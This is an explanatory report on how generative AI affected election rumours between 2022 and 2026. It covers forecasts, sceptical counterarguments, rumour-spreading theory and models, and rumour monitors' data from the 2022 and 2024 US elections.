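# How generative AI changed election rumours, 2022 to 2026

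## What people expected generative AI to do to election rumours

An election rumour is an unverified story about a vote or its candidates that spreads from person to person, such as a claim that a county threw away ballots or that a candidate is hiding an illness. It may prove true, false or partly true. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It reached the general public in 2022, and over the next two years many researchers, officials and journalists predicted that it would transform how false stories spread at election time. A smaller group expected very little to change. Dozens of countries have held elections since then, most recently the US midterms of 3 November 2026, so both predictions can now be checked against what happened.

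### Rumours, deepfakes and cheap fakes

Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues (2022), in *10 Factors That Shape a Rumor's Capacity for Online Virality*, define rumours as unverified, unofficial information that circulates from person to person, and they note that some rumours turn out to be true. They wrote as members of the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of US researchers who tracked false claims in real time during the 2020 and 2022 elections. Misinformation is false, whatever the sharer's intent, while disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads in order to deceive. An analyst therefore has to know the facts to call a story misinformation, and the motive as well to call it disinformation. Both may be unknown on election night. Spiro and Starbird (2023), in *Rumors Have Rules*, give this as a reason their team returned to the word "rumour", and they add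 that analysts lose the public's trust when they call a story false and it turns out to be true.

In September 2024 a Montana newspaper correctly reported that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, was missing from ballots for overseas voters. Officials quickly fixed the error, but accusations had already begun to spread, mostly among Democrats, that the Republican secretary of state had left her off on purpose, as Starbird and Prochaska recount in *Misinformation is more than just bad facts*. The faulty ballot is this rumour's evidence, meaning the photo, video or account that a rumour points to. The accusation is its frame, the interpretation that gives the evidence a meaning. Starbird and her co-authors had written in 2022 that a rumour's evidence may be fabricated or deliberately taken out of context, but that perhaps most commonly people have just misinterpreted it.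 Generative AI mainly helps with fabrication. It does much less for someone who already has a real photo of a jammed voting machine and wants others to suspect fraud.

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or substantially altered with generative AI. Examples include the AI pictures of threatened cats and ducks that spread on social media in September 2024, after Donald Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitians in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. A deepfake is synthetic media that depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not, or a real event as it did not happen. One example is the phone call that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024 in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice. A cheap fake is misleading media made without generative AI, by cutting, slowing, staging or false captioning. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero 2024) describes a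 staged video in which a real woman falsely said that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Usage varies. Tuquero uses "cheap fake" only for genuine footage with deceptive edits, and some researchers call any AI-made picture a deepfake.

### What the tools could do in 2022 and can do in 2026

Deepfakes used to take a lot of work to make. Around 2018 a New York Times reporter used a program called FakeApp to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt, and needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt for a semi-realistic result, according to *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), the law article that first set out the dangers at length. By late 2022 anyone could type a sentence into an image generator such as Stable Diffusion and get a picture in seconds. Voice cloning from a small sample was arriving at about the same time, but video from a written prompt was still mostly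 a laboratory demonstration. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which writes fluent text on request, on 30 November 2022, three weeks after that year's midterms. The midterms therefore serve as a baseline, though an imperfect one because image generators were already public.

That last gap closed in 2025, when Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 began to turn a written request into a short clip with matching speech. In May 2026 Euronews's *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?* (2026) described AI video, images and audio as indistinguishable from reality, without presenting this as new. R Street Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that people mostly had to seek AI tools out in 2024, whereas many now come built into common apps. Findings from 2023 and 2024 are about much weaker fakes than those that can be made now.

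### The predictions

The most common fear was that generative AI would greatly increase the volume of false content. Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, ranked generative AI third among the world's top risks for 2023. Its report *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) argued that once anyone can make content, its volume "rises exponentially" and most citizens can no longer reliably tell fact from fiction. *How AI Puts Elections at Risk* (Panditharatne and Giansiracusa, 2023), written that June for the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that generative AI would make influence campaigns cheaper. In 2016 Russian state-affiliated organisations had hundreds of employees and more than a million dollars a month for their campaign to influence the US election, and with generative AI a fraction of the staff could do as much. The paper also argued that the software was unusually well suited to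 producing election lies, because the same false stories return at every American election and the text and pictures from which the models learned are already full of them.

"I expect a tsunami of misinformation," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press in December 2023, adding that he hoped to be wrong. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years, in large part because of AI. Earlier, in April 2022, the report *Facing Reality* by Europol, the EU's police agency, cited an estimate by unnamed experts that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. People have often repeated that figure, but it has little to do with elections because it covers all online content, whether or not it is harmful or widely read.

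Some also predicted that fakes would become more convincing. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa pointed out that Russian operations had often given themselves away through bad grammar and misused idioms, which a language model would fix. Their opening example was a clip from February 2023 in which Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, seemed to shrug off police killings. The clip was probably made with AI, and it drew thousands of views just before the vote. Etzioni imagined a worse case, in which a fake of Biden being rushed to hospital fooled people days before an election.

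Chesney and Citron thought deepfakes were especially likely to go viral, because people share what others share and like what is new and alarming. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker (2024) made a better and much more careful argument in *Misunderstood mechanics*, an essay for the Brookings Institution. They wrote that nearly every false story goes unseen but a few "win the lottery", so each extra fake adds another chance that one will spread widely. They also thought that TikTok, which recommends videos from strangers, might carry fakes to people outside the partisan circles where false stories had mostly stayed. They presented both ideas as assumptions that needed rigorous testing.

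Another prediction was that people would dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Chesney and Citron called the advantage a person gains this way the liar's dividend. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa cite Gabon, where the government released a video to prove the president was alive after he went abroad for medical treatment in 2018. Opponents called it a forgery. The video was probably authentic, but by then the charge was believable. Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, asked when such a lie would benefit the liar. In their account, the liar weighs the chance that someone can prove the recording genuine, how powerful the public thinks AI is, whom the public trusts, and the penalty for being caught. A candidate who denies a recording personally gets the most attention and runs the most risk. A supporter can deny it instead, or the campaign can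 just say that nobody knows what to trust these days. If Goldstein and Lohn are right, frightening people about deepfakes increases the liar's dividend.

Finally, many observers expected the platforms to fail. Swenson and Fernando (2023), in *As social media guardrails fade and AI deepfakes go mainstream*, reported that X, Meta and YouTube had together removed 17 policies against hate and misinformation, by the advocacy group Free Press's count, and had laid off thousands of staff since 2020, including some moderators. Kate Starbird, the University of Washington researcher cited above, said that having smaller teams "sets the stage for things to be worse in 2024 than in 2020". Eric Schmidt, a former chair of Google, had predicted in June 2023 that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" and had blamed social media, according to The Information. Part of this forecast has nothing to do with AI,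 since a platform that fires its moderators will also miss fakes made without AI.

### The sceptics

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) called the fears overblown in *Misinformation reloaded?*, the fullest forecast on the other side, published that autumn. Extra supply, they argue, matters only if false stories are scarce or if people want more of them than they can find. They think neither is true, because false stories are already very easy to invent and most go unnoticed. A small, very active minority accounts for most of the consumption, and those people seek out false stories because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa were alarmed that election lies repeat themselves, but the repetition fits this argument well, since a new picture adds little if the old story still satisfies its audience.

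On the quality of fakes, Simon, Altay and Mercier note that Photoshop has long let people make convincing ones, yet fact-checkers struggle mostly with crude edits and real pictures used out of context. They also estimate that, because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for misinformation to overtake it. That is a strange threshold, because misinformation can do harm without overtaking the news. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker observe that in an evenly split electorate, something that sways almost no one can still decide the result.

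They also doubted fears of personalised propaganda, since better text doesn't lower the cost of getting it in front of people. The liar's dividend existed well before the new tools. By 2017, Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a genuine recording of him boasting about groping women. They thought that whether such a denial works depends on partisanship and trust in the person making it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) had reached a similar view a few months earlier in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, writing that generative AI "merely gives bad actors a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

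The main disagreement in 2023 was over whether more false posts would lead to more viral ones, and argument alone could not settle it. If each false post has one chance in 100,000 of reaching a mass audience, a thousand posts give about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds, and 100,000 posts give about 63%. This holds only if the odds per post stay fixed as posts multiply. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that attention is finite, so only a limited number of things can go viral in a week. On that view, a hundred times as many posts would cut each one's chance to roughly a hundredth, and AI would change which falsehoods go viral but not how many.

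The sceptics acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, and that they could not rule out a larger effect elsewhere. Two of them, Simon and Altay, have since restated the case with more evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). The fear has also returned. The R Street Institute judged that AI had done far less in 2024 than people had feared, but warned that better tools might bring the harm in 2026.

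### What would count against each prediction

The prediction that AI will flood elections with misinformation is hard to test because it contains several claims. Simon and Altay separate three of them: that AI increases the production of falsehoods more than that of reliable material, that people see the result, and that it persuades them. Prevalence and reach help distinguish the first two. Prevalence is the fraction of a given body of material that is AI-made. A prevalence figure is meaningless unless that body is specified, since it might be all posts in a feed or only the falsehoods that fact-checkers chose to examine. Reach is how many views or people a post or class of posts gets. The table restates each prediction in a form that evidence could disprove. In its last row, a provenance label is a notice or embedded record telling viewers that a file was made or altered with AI.

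| Prediction | A form that evidence could contradict | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Far more false material | AI-made items form a large and growing share of false election claims, and the total number of such claims grows too | Rumour monitors' records, fact-checkers' tallies, samples of whole feeds |
| More convincing material | People believe a claim more often with an AI fake attached than with a cheap fake or plain text | Experiments that assign versions at random |
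| Wider reach | AI-made posts get more views than similar posts without AI, or reach people who rarely met false stories before | View counts, records of what users saw, traced cases |
| Easier denial | A politician who calls a genuine recording fake keeps more support than one who apologises or stays silent, and the gap widens as awareness of AI grows | Experiments, and cases of real denials |
| Platforms unable to cope | Most AI election fakes stay up without a provenance label until they have had most of their views | Outside tests of labelling and removal, companies' own reports |

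Etzioni's hospital video fits none of these rows well because it is a forecast of one rare event at the worst moment, and several quiet elections are only weak evidence against that. The sceptics' forecast can fail too, if AI-made falsehoods increase the total amount of falsehood that people see, or find a large audience outside the small minority who already looked for it.

Most of the evidence comes from these votes. India and Indonesia matter more than their place in the list suggests, because they are not among the rich democracies about which the sceptics were confident.

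- United States, midterms: 8 November 2022
- Slovakia, parliament: 30 September 2023
- Indonesia, president and parliament: 14 February 2024
- India, parliament: 19 April to 1 June 2024
- European Parliament: 6 to 9 June 2024
- France, parliament: 30 June and 7 July 2024
- United Kingdom, parliament: 4 July 2024
- United States, president and Congress: 5 November 2024, after primaries that began in January
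- Germany, parliament: 23 February 2025
- Canada, parliament: 28 April 2025
- United States, midterms: 3 November 2026

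## How rumours spread, and what the models say about cheap fakes

Researchers had studied rumours for nearly eighty years before people could generate pictures from text. Psychologists and sociologists wrote about why people pass rumours on, and mathematicians later worked out how far a rumour spreads under simple assumptions about how people meet and share it. Very little of this work mentions AI, so we can only infer how it applies to AI fakes. It does help with the 2023 dispute over whether more false posts mean more viral ones.

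### Importance, ambiguity and the demand for news

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists, collected and tested rumours during the Second World War. In a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, they argued that rumours about a subject circulate in proportion to its importance and its ambiguity in people's lives. They later wrote this "basic law of rumour" as a product, strength = importance × ambiguity. Under this formula, a subject produces no rumours if nobody cares about it or if everyone has the facts.

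Allport and Postman's main example was Pearl Harbor. The attack mattered to every American, and wartime censorship left people unsure how bad the losses were. On 20 February 1942 they asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than officially reported, and 68% thought so. Three days later President Roosevelt gave a speech denying the rumours. Among similar students who had heard or read it, about 44% still believed that the government was hiding losses, compared with about two thirds of those who had missed it. Students who followed the speech may have trusted Roosevelt more to begin with, so even this modest difference may overstate its effect.

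The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani pointed out in his encyclopedia article *Rumor* that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship between rumour, importance and ambiguity, though he thought the formula identified the right variables. Under the formula, a deepfake that everyone believes reduces ambiguity, so people have less to speculate about and the story becomes an accepted falsehood rather than a rumour. A fake that half the audience doubts adds ambiguity, as does the general knowledge that any recording might be fake, because it makes people unsure about genuine ones. Deepfakes don't change the importance of the subject, so a slow count in a safe seat interests few people, however convincing the video is.

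Shibutani saw rumour as a way for a group to solve a problem. When people want more information than official channels supply, as they may before an election, they pool what they know and settle on whichever explanation seems most plausible given what they already take for granted. He cites a wartime study by Theodore Caplow, who found that many rumours among American soldiers in the South Pacific grew more accurate as they spread, because the men checked them and stopped listening to unreliable tellers. Kate Starbird's team at the University of Washington expected to find the same thing online. But in *A Spotlight on Rumors*, a lecture on more than a decade of this research, Starbird (2025) reported that the crowd rarely corrected itself and that rumours repeatedly outran verified facts.

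Shibutani doubted that propagandists can plant a rumour at will, because the people who pass it on reshape it into something they find plausible. He thought propagandists did better when they exploited a rumour already in circulation or staged events that made one more credible. Image and video generators let them stage such events cheaply. He also thought that denials and threats of prosecution rarely work against inconvenient rumours. Convincing people that the enemy had a powerful propaganda machine did seem to work, because they could then blame any unwelcome story on it and ignore the story. This is very close to the liar's dividend, which Chesney and Citron named some fifty years later.

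### The ten factors of 2022

Seven weeks before the 2022 midterms, Starbird and colleagues at the Election Integrity Partnership published a checklist of ten factors that affect a rumour's chance of going viral, drawing on Allport, Postman and Shibutani. A companion document, *Rumoring Threat Framework for Election Officials* (Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues, 2022), turns the factors into questions an official can ask in advance, such as whether the county expects a long wait between the close of polls and the result. The framework was published before ChatGPT and does not cover AI, so the last column of this table is inference.

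| Factor | What raises it at an election | Can generative AI change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty or ambiguity | Slow counts, early reports that later change | Partly: a disputed fake adds a question, and doubt spreads to real recordings |
| Low trust in media and officials | Officials' past mistakes, the loss of local newspapers | Hardly, within one campaign |
| Significance | A close race, or a fault that could affect many votes | No |
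| Familiarity and repetition | Old themes such as discarded ballots or dead voters | Yes: software can retell one story in endless wordings |
| Compelling evidence | A photo, a video, a first-hand account | Yes, directly |
| Emotional appeal | Anger at a villain, or a good joke | Yes |
| Novelty | A new detail on an old theme | Yes |
| Participatory potential | Voters can add their own photos and experiences | Partly: more people can make pictures, but most already had something real to add |
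| Position in the social network | An account with a large following picks the story up | No: a fake starts with whatever followers its poster has |
| Inauthentic amplification | Bots and fake accounts that post copied text | Yes: fake accounts no longer need to post identical text |

Generative AI can directly change five of the framework's ten factors. But the framework doesn't weight them, so it doesn't show how much a rumour gains when one factor rises and the others stay the same. Several of the five were also easy to raise without AI. According to the framework, the strongest rumours combine something old with something new, such as the familiar claim that someone found discarded ballots and the fresh detail that they were in a remote ditch. People can invent a detail like that without AI.

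Network position may well be the most important factor. Rumours from small accounts usually need an influencer to share them, and influencers must decide whether to risk their reputation on a claim. A well-made fake might persuade more of them to take that risk, or it might deter them if they fear someone will expose it, and the checklist cannot be used to predict which.

Familiarity also affects belief directly. Floyd Allport and Milton Lepkin found in 1945 that the best predictor of whether someone believed a rumour was how often they had heard it before, a finding related to what psychologists now call the illusory truth effect. A language model can repeat a rumour many times. Even so, people forward rumours they only half believe, as long as the story fits their sense of what tends to happen in the world, which comes from years of earlier stories.

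### Evidence and frames

Compelling evidence is the factor that AI most obviously affects, but the Washington team came to think that false evidence is a minor cause of misleading election rumours. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Emma Spiro and Starbird retell a case from spring 1954, when the US government was testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific and drivers near Seattle began to notice small pits in their windscreens. Some blamed vandals and others blamed sand fleas, and then a rumour spread that the cause was nuclear fallout. The pits were real, but drivers had never looked so closely before, and the bomb tests gave them a frightening explanation for what they saw.

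Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron (2025), in *What is going on?*, built this into a general account of election rumours, starting from the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of how people make sense of events. Someone who meets puzzling evidence picks a frame that seems to explain it. The frame then leads them to notice further evidence that fits and overlook the rest. On this account, a false rumour can come from bad evidence or from sound evidence in the wrong frame, and a propagandist can manipulate either the evidence or the frame.

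The clearest case is the Sharpie rumour of 2020. That June, Donald Trump tweeted that the election would be rigged, and he and his allies repeated the claim for months. On election day, people in several parts of the country posted that poll workers had given them Sharpies and that the ink had bled through the ballot. Most of the early posts expressed worry or told other voters to bring their own pen. Officials in Arizona explained the same day that the ballots were meant for Sharpies and that the bleed-through would not affect counting. As more people shared their fears, the posts grew suspicious, and eventually users accused officials of deliberately throwing out Trump voters' ballots. The rumour spread widely when a few accounts with very large audiences picked it up, some of them as if merely asking questions. They pushed the fraud version right after Fox News had called Arizona for Joe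 Biden, and Trump's two adult sons joined in.

Nobody needed a fake to spread the rumour. The officials' correction addressed the evidence, but by then a growing number of people were worried about whether the officials themselves were honest. A perfect image generator would have added little, since anyone could photograph their own ballot.

Two years later the team measured part of this process. On 8 November 2022 vote-counting machines in Maricopa County, Arizona, failed to read some ballots, and staff told the affected voters to put them in a slot called "Box 3" to be counted elsewhere. Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron sampled 479 of the 1.8 million tweets about the Arizona election posted on 8 and 9 November. The sample combined some of the most-quoted tweets, the comments people added when quoting them, and 60 tweets chosen at random for comparison. Three trained coders recorded what evidence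 each tweet offered and how it framed that evidence.

Of the heavily quoted tweets, 82% offered some evidence, against 45% of the random ones. Nearly all the tweets about election administration (94%) carried a frame, though only about 39% stated it outright, and the most influential accounts did so less often. In 78% the frame was that the election was badly run or crooked, and in 12% that it was sound. Some popular tweets reported a problem without a frame, and the people who quoted them supplied the accusation, a pattern the researchers call "call and response". Of the quoters' comments, 17% escalated the original frame, for example from mismanagement to fraud, while 27% pushed back against it.

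The most visible material in this large election rumour tended to contain something concrete, and much of it was accurate. The sample is small, though, and covers one state, one platform and two days. The gap between 82% and 45% doesn't prove that evidence makes people share, because the most quoted accounts may be the ones with someone at the polling place.

*Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024) compared 2022 with 2020 by coding about a thousand tweets on ten rumours. In 2020 people repeatedly spelled out the story of a stolen election. By 2022 influential accounts needed only to refer to it, for example by posting a video of a faulty machine and leaving followers to draw the conclusion. Caulfield noticed the same shift in autumn 2022, writing in *Rumors, Conspiracy Theories, and Unsubstantiated Claims About Voting* that fraud stories had become deeply familiar to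 people who barely knew them two years before. Generative AI had no part in this shift, so later changes in election rumours that look like its effect may have other causes.

Cheap fakes fit the evidence-frame account. In February 2024 an aspiring online creator filmed interviews with migrants, then edited and captioned them to falsely suggest that undocumented people were planning to vote. According to Starbird and Prochaska, the video matched two frames that were already prominent, that elections are rigged and that immigration is harmful. Its views rose sharply after large accounts on X shared it, and Elon Musk replied to one of the posts with an exclamation mark. The creator soon appeared on Fox News. A generated video would probably have added little, since the audience was already inclined to believe the claim and the footage was good enough to support it.

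In the Springfield pets rumour, people also used AI pictures to join in. A Facebook user in Ohio shared a false suspicion about a neighbour's missing cat, and influencers spread the story to larger audiences. Activists then used AI tools to make joke pictures of Trump rescuing animals. Shibutani had noted that bored people often pass on rumours for enjoyment without believing them, and pictures shared for that reason hardly need to be realistic.

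On this account, AI fabrication should matter more in rumours about what candidates said and did than in rumours about ballots. Real photos of jammed voting machines are easy to find, but real recordings of a candidate confessing to a crime are rare. Somebody who wants one has to fake it, and a good fake was difficult to make before voice cloning and video generation.

### When everyone has already heard

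In 1965 D. J. Daley and D. G. Kendall published a mathematical model of how far a rumour travels. It divides a population into people who have not heard the rumour, people who are spreading it, and people who know it but have stopped. Spreaders meet others at random and tell them the rumour. A spreader who meets someone who already knows it stops spreading it. By the time no spreaders remain, about a fifth of the population still has not heard the rumour.

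Duan and Ganesh (2020), in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, analyse a slightly simpler version of the model by Daniel Maki and Maynard Thompson, in which only the person who started the conversation stops spreading the rumour. Counting conversations shows why about a fifth of people never hear it. Let *N* be the size of the population, which is large, and let θ (theta) be the fraction who never hear the rumour.

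1. Each person who hears the rumour becomes a spreader and goes on until one attempt fails. So the number of failed attempts equals the number of people who hear, *N*(1−θ).
2. Each of those people, apart from the one who started it, learned the rumour through exactly one successful attempt. That adds another *N*(1−θ), for a total of about 2*N*(1−θ) attempts.
3. Each attempt reaches a random member of the population, so one particular person escapes a single attempt with probability 1 − 1/*N*, and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/*N*) raised to the power 2*N*(1−θ). For large *N* this is e^(−2(1−θ)).
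4. The chance that a given person escapes every attempt is the same thing as the fraction who never hear.

The result is an equation with θ on both sides:

θ = e^(−2(1−θ))

One solution is θ = 1, where the rumour never gets going. The other is θ ≈ 0.203, since 2 × 0.797 is 1.594 and e^(−1.594) is 0.203. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (2020) notes that Daley and Kendall's original rules lead to the same equations in a large population, so the figure of about a fifth holds for both versions.

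In the same calculation, if a tenth of the population starts out spreading the story, rather than one person, the share who never hear it falls only from 20.3% to 20.1%, because the extra spreaders mostly meet people who already know it. A campaign that uses AI to launch one story from thousands of accounts would therefore spread it faster but reach hardly any more people.

Persistence makes a much larger difference. Duan and Ganesh let spreaders continue until they have failed *k* times, which changes the 2 in the equation to *k* + 1. With *k* = 2, the share of people who never hear the rumour drops to about 6%, and with *k* = 3 to about 2%. Generative AI could plausibly make spreaders more persistent, since a person who is tired of telling an old story may tell it again if there is a new picture to show, even to friends who have heard it.

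The model is crude, since everyone in it meets everyone else and nobody disbelieves the story or finds it dull. Real rumours spread more among people interested in the subject. In the 1940s, Leon Festinger and colleagues traced a rumour about a nursery-school organiser in a housing project and found that it had reached 62% of residents with children aged one to five and 28% of the others. So the figure of four fifths makes most sense within a group that already cares, such as the committed followers of one party, and it doesn't carry over to a whole electorate.

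### Cascades that die out

Most posts never come near saturating an audience, and a different calculation suits them. A cascade is all the shares that descend from one original post. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further shares that one share produces. Counting the original post as the first share, a post leads on average to R further shares, those lead to R × R, and so on. As long as R is below 1 the series has a finite sum:

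1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1−R)

When R is 0.5, the average cascade contains 2 shares. The average rises to 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. When R is 1 or above, the formula no longer works, and a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of people who haven't seen it. The Daley–Kendall model describes this case.

AI might let someone spreading false stories post more. At R = 0.8, a hundred posts produce 500 shares on average, and a thousand posts produce 5,000. This tenfold increase is the most that ten times as many posts can produce, because it assumes that the new posts take no shares from the old ones. If attention is limited, the posts compete for it. Suppose an audience will make 1,000 shares of this sort of material in a week. A hundred posts can then average 10 shares each, which corresponds to R = 0.9. With 500 posts, the average falls to 2 shares and R drops to 0.5, while the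 total stays at 1,000 shares.

Or AI might make each post more shareable. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average cascade with no extra posts, and raising it to 0.95 doubles it again. If attention were unlimited, ten times as many posts would still produce more sharing than one doubling of the average cascade. But a small rise in R has a larger effect the closer R is to 1. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 enlarges the average cascade by only about 12%.

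Averages also don't show the chance of a large cascade, which is what people worry about. In a simple model where the number of further shares from each share varies at random around R (a Poisson distribution), a post at R = 0.8 has about a 0.14% chance of reaching 100 shares, and a post at R = 0.9 about 1.7%, some twelve times higher. Sharing on real platforms is far more uneven. One share by an account with a million followers can set off thousands more, while most shares set off none, and a platform's ranking algorithm also determines who sees a post. A fake's R therefore depends a great deal on who shares it, which AI does not control.

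### Do supply or demand set the limit?

Rosnow and Fine (1976), in *Rumor and Gossip*, compared the spread of hearsay to trade in goods and services. In those terms, the sceptics of 2023 held that making false stories more cheaply would not lead people to consume more of them, because the stories already cost almost nothing to make and people's attention was limited. If they are right, AI will mostly replace cheap fakes, and people will see different-looking falsehoods but about as many as before.

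Two of these steps are weaker than they look. The claim that fakes were already nearly free is true of captions, crops and slowed-down clips, which all need real footage. But a fake recording of a named politician saying a particular sentence used to be expensive to make and is now cheap. The argument from limited attention also has a gap, because even if people's total attention is fixed, the share that goes to false election stories may not be. A gripping fake can draw viewers away from football highlights or cooking videos, and neither Shibutani's account nor any of the equations rules that out.

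The strongest reply to the sceptics is that realistic evidence may make people more willing to share a story. AI would then raise R, the average number of new shares each share leads to, and when R is near 1 even a small rise matters. AI also makes it easier for an author to experiment. If an author posts ten versions of a false picture once each, with R values spaced evenly from 0.5 to 0.95, they produce about 59 shares in all. An author who sees which version did best and posts that one ten times instead can expect 200. Before generative AI, few people would have made ten versions of a picture, because it took ten times the work. Now it takes scarcely more work than making one, and even an author with no strategy benefits, because users' reactions determine which versions spread.

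Sceptics have reasonable objections to this. Captions are as easy to vary as pictures, and by its hundredth showing the winning picture is reaching people who have already seen it, so the 200 is an upper limit. More importantly, people don't have to find a picture realistic to share it. The pets images spread as jokes, and the Sharpie photos spread because they were real and fitted a suspicion. If people mostly share what amuses them or confirms what they already believe, then realism adds little to R, and the improvement in video since 2022 matters less than it seems.

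On balance, the sceptics' argument looks sound for rumours about how elections are run, where real evidence is plentiful and the frame was in place long before 2022. It looks much weaker for rumours that invent things candidates said or did, where AI removes a real obstacle. Theory cannot determine the size of the effect on R, which has to be measured.

### What monitors would see under each account

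If Allport, Postman and Shibutani are right, the number of rumours rises with the stakes and with doubt. Monitors should then record bursts of rumours on election day and during slow counts in close states, and very few after a quick, clear result. The release of a new video generator should not visibly change the totals. A decisive election in a year with excellent AI should produce fewer rumours about fraud than a close election in a year without it.

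If the evidence-frame account is right, most entries in a monitor's log should begin with a genuine photo, document or experience, and the same few themes should recur at each election and be visible in advance. According to 1619 Education's *The Rumor Clinic*, Starbird's team met before the Trump–Harris debate of September 2024 because rumours tend to appear the day after a debate, but the frames behind them already exist. AI pictures should mostly appear after a rumour has started, as illustrations and jokes, and outright fabrications should be mainly about candidates.

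The Daley–Kendall model implies that each story spreads quickly within one community and stops once most members know it, however many accounts push it at the start. The effect of AI would be that old stories return more often because somebody has made new pictures for them.

Under the economic arguments, if AI merely replaces cheap fakes, the AI-made fraction of false items should rise while the number of items and their combined views stay about level. If production cost was the obstacle, those totals should rise too. If AI raises R, posts with AI-made evidence should spread further than similar posts without it, with most of the gain in a handful of very large cascades. A monitoring team that lists distinct rumours could easily miss this growth from one election to the next, because it counts a story with 200 shares and a story with two million as one entry each.

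## What rumour monitors recorded in 2022, 2024 and 2026

Rumour monitors are teams who watch social media during a campaign, log each new rumour and try to work out where it came from. They log rumours whether or not AI was involved, so their records can show how often AI is used in them. A collection of deepfakes can't show this. But each team decides beforehand which rumours to log. The University of Washington's projects in 2022 and 2024 both left out personal attacks on candidates, which is where AI fabrication ought to matter most.

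### Twitter in 2022

*ElectionRumors2022* (Schafer, Duskin and colleagues, 2024) covers 135 rumours about the 2022 midterms and the 1.81 million tweets that carried them between 5 September and 1 December. The researchers began with 446 million tweets containing words such as "ballot" or "fraud". Fifteen undergraduates searched Twitter in daily shifts for new claims, and other researchers investigated each lead and wrote a search query to find the matching tweets. In early 2023 three of the team reviewed the list and kept only rumours that were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so the data leave out rumours that proved true. Twitter's feed also dropped about 12% of retweets overall and 20% in election week, so the counts are too low, especially in election week, when rumours were most common.

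Rumour tweets peaked on election day and fell to less than a fifth of the peak within about 24 hours. In 2020, they had stayed high for weeks while the presidency was in dispute. The table lists the ten largest rumours by Schafer and colleagues' count, with the event or evidence behind each.

| Rumour | Tweets | What it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot scanners fail in Maricopa County, Arizona | 224,384 | A real fault on election day |
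| Kari Lake, Republican candidate for governor of Arizona, relays voters' complaints | 110,681 | Voters' own accounts, on video |
| Arizona counts far more slowly than Florida | 105,951 | Real counts, without the reasons for the difference |
| The election software company Konnech has ties to China | 62,576 | Prosecutors' accusation, later dropped, that it stored poll workers' data there |
| Arizona Republicans win lesser offices but not the governorship | 58,505 | Real results |
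| The Justice Department will observe voting in 24 states | 54,905 | A real announcement |
| A graphic naming an Arizona winner airs before the vote | 51,312 | A test graphic that a television station showed by mistake |
| Louis DeJoy is in charge of mail ballots | 49,315 | DeJoy did run the Postal Service |
| Milwaukee fires an election official for fraud | 48,273 | A real dismissal |
| Colorado sends registration notices to 30,000 non-citizens | 45,951 | Real postcards, sent in error |

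Nine of the ten started from something real, and the other from voters' testimony. None of them required an image generator, and the comparison between Arizona and Florida didn't even require a photograph. Arizona was slow partly because voters handed in more than 290,000 mail ballots on election day, over 70% more than in 2020. Schafer and colleagues suggest that earlier rumours about postal voting and drop boxes may have led people to hold their ballots back, which would mean that those rumours helped cause the delay that set off the new one.

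The released data don't label AI-made media, but they do give a rough upper limit on how common it was. Photos, videos and animations uploaded to Twitter appeared in 11.5% of the rumour tweets, up from 6.5% in 2020. The share with AI-made uploads must be far lower, because the most-shared videos were ordinary footage of queues and poll workers. The limit doesn't cover AI-written text or pictures on linked sites, though ChatGPT came out only the day before the collection ended.

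Right-leaning accounts posted 79% of the rumour tweets and left-leaning accounts 18%. Part of that gap came from Arizona, since more than half of the right-leaning tweets were about rumours from that state, against 14.7% of the left-leaning ones. Outside Arizona, the right still posted more than twice as much. The most-retweeted 1% of users received 84% of all retweets, almost the same as in 2020, but the share that went to the top 0.1% fell from 58% to 40%. This may be because Twitter had suspended Donald Trump and many of his supporters in between, though the data aren't enough to confirm it.

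### The University of Washington's shifts in 2024

In 2024 the university's Center for an Informed Public ran the project without its former partners. Tomson, Starbird and colleagues (2025) describe the routine in detail in *Being Sensemakers*. Twenty-one researchers took part, including eight undergraduates who worked ten hours a week from mid-September.

1. In a two-hour "discovery" shift, held at least twice a day, the undergraduates searched for posts about how the election was being run. On X they used a commercial tool called Brandwatch. On TikTok, where searching for text worked badly, they scrolled through the feeds of accounts set up to resemble members of different communities. Smaller efforts covered Telegram, Bluesky and Truth Social.
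2. They logged each relevant post as an "artifact" in a shared database and tagged it. The shift leader then wrote a note for the next team.
3. In a three-hour "analysis" shift, graduate students grouped the artifacts into rumours, traced who had spread them, and phoned experts when they didn't understand a procedure.
4. Several people edited each write-up before publication. The Center for an Informed Public (2024) planned to publish short notes within two hours, articles on single rumours within two days and longer analyses within two weeks. It also sent out regular memos listing smaller rumours that might grow.

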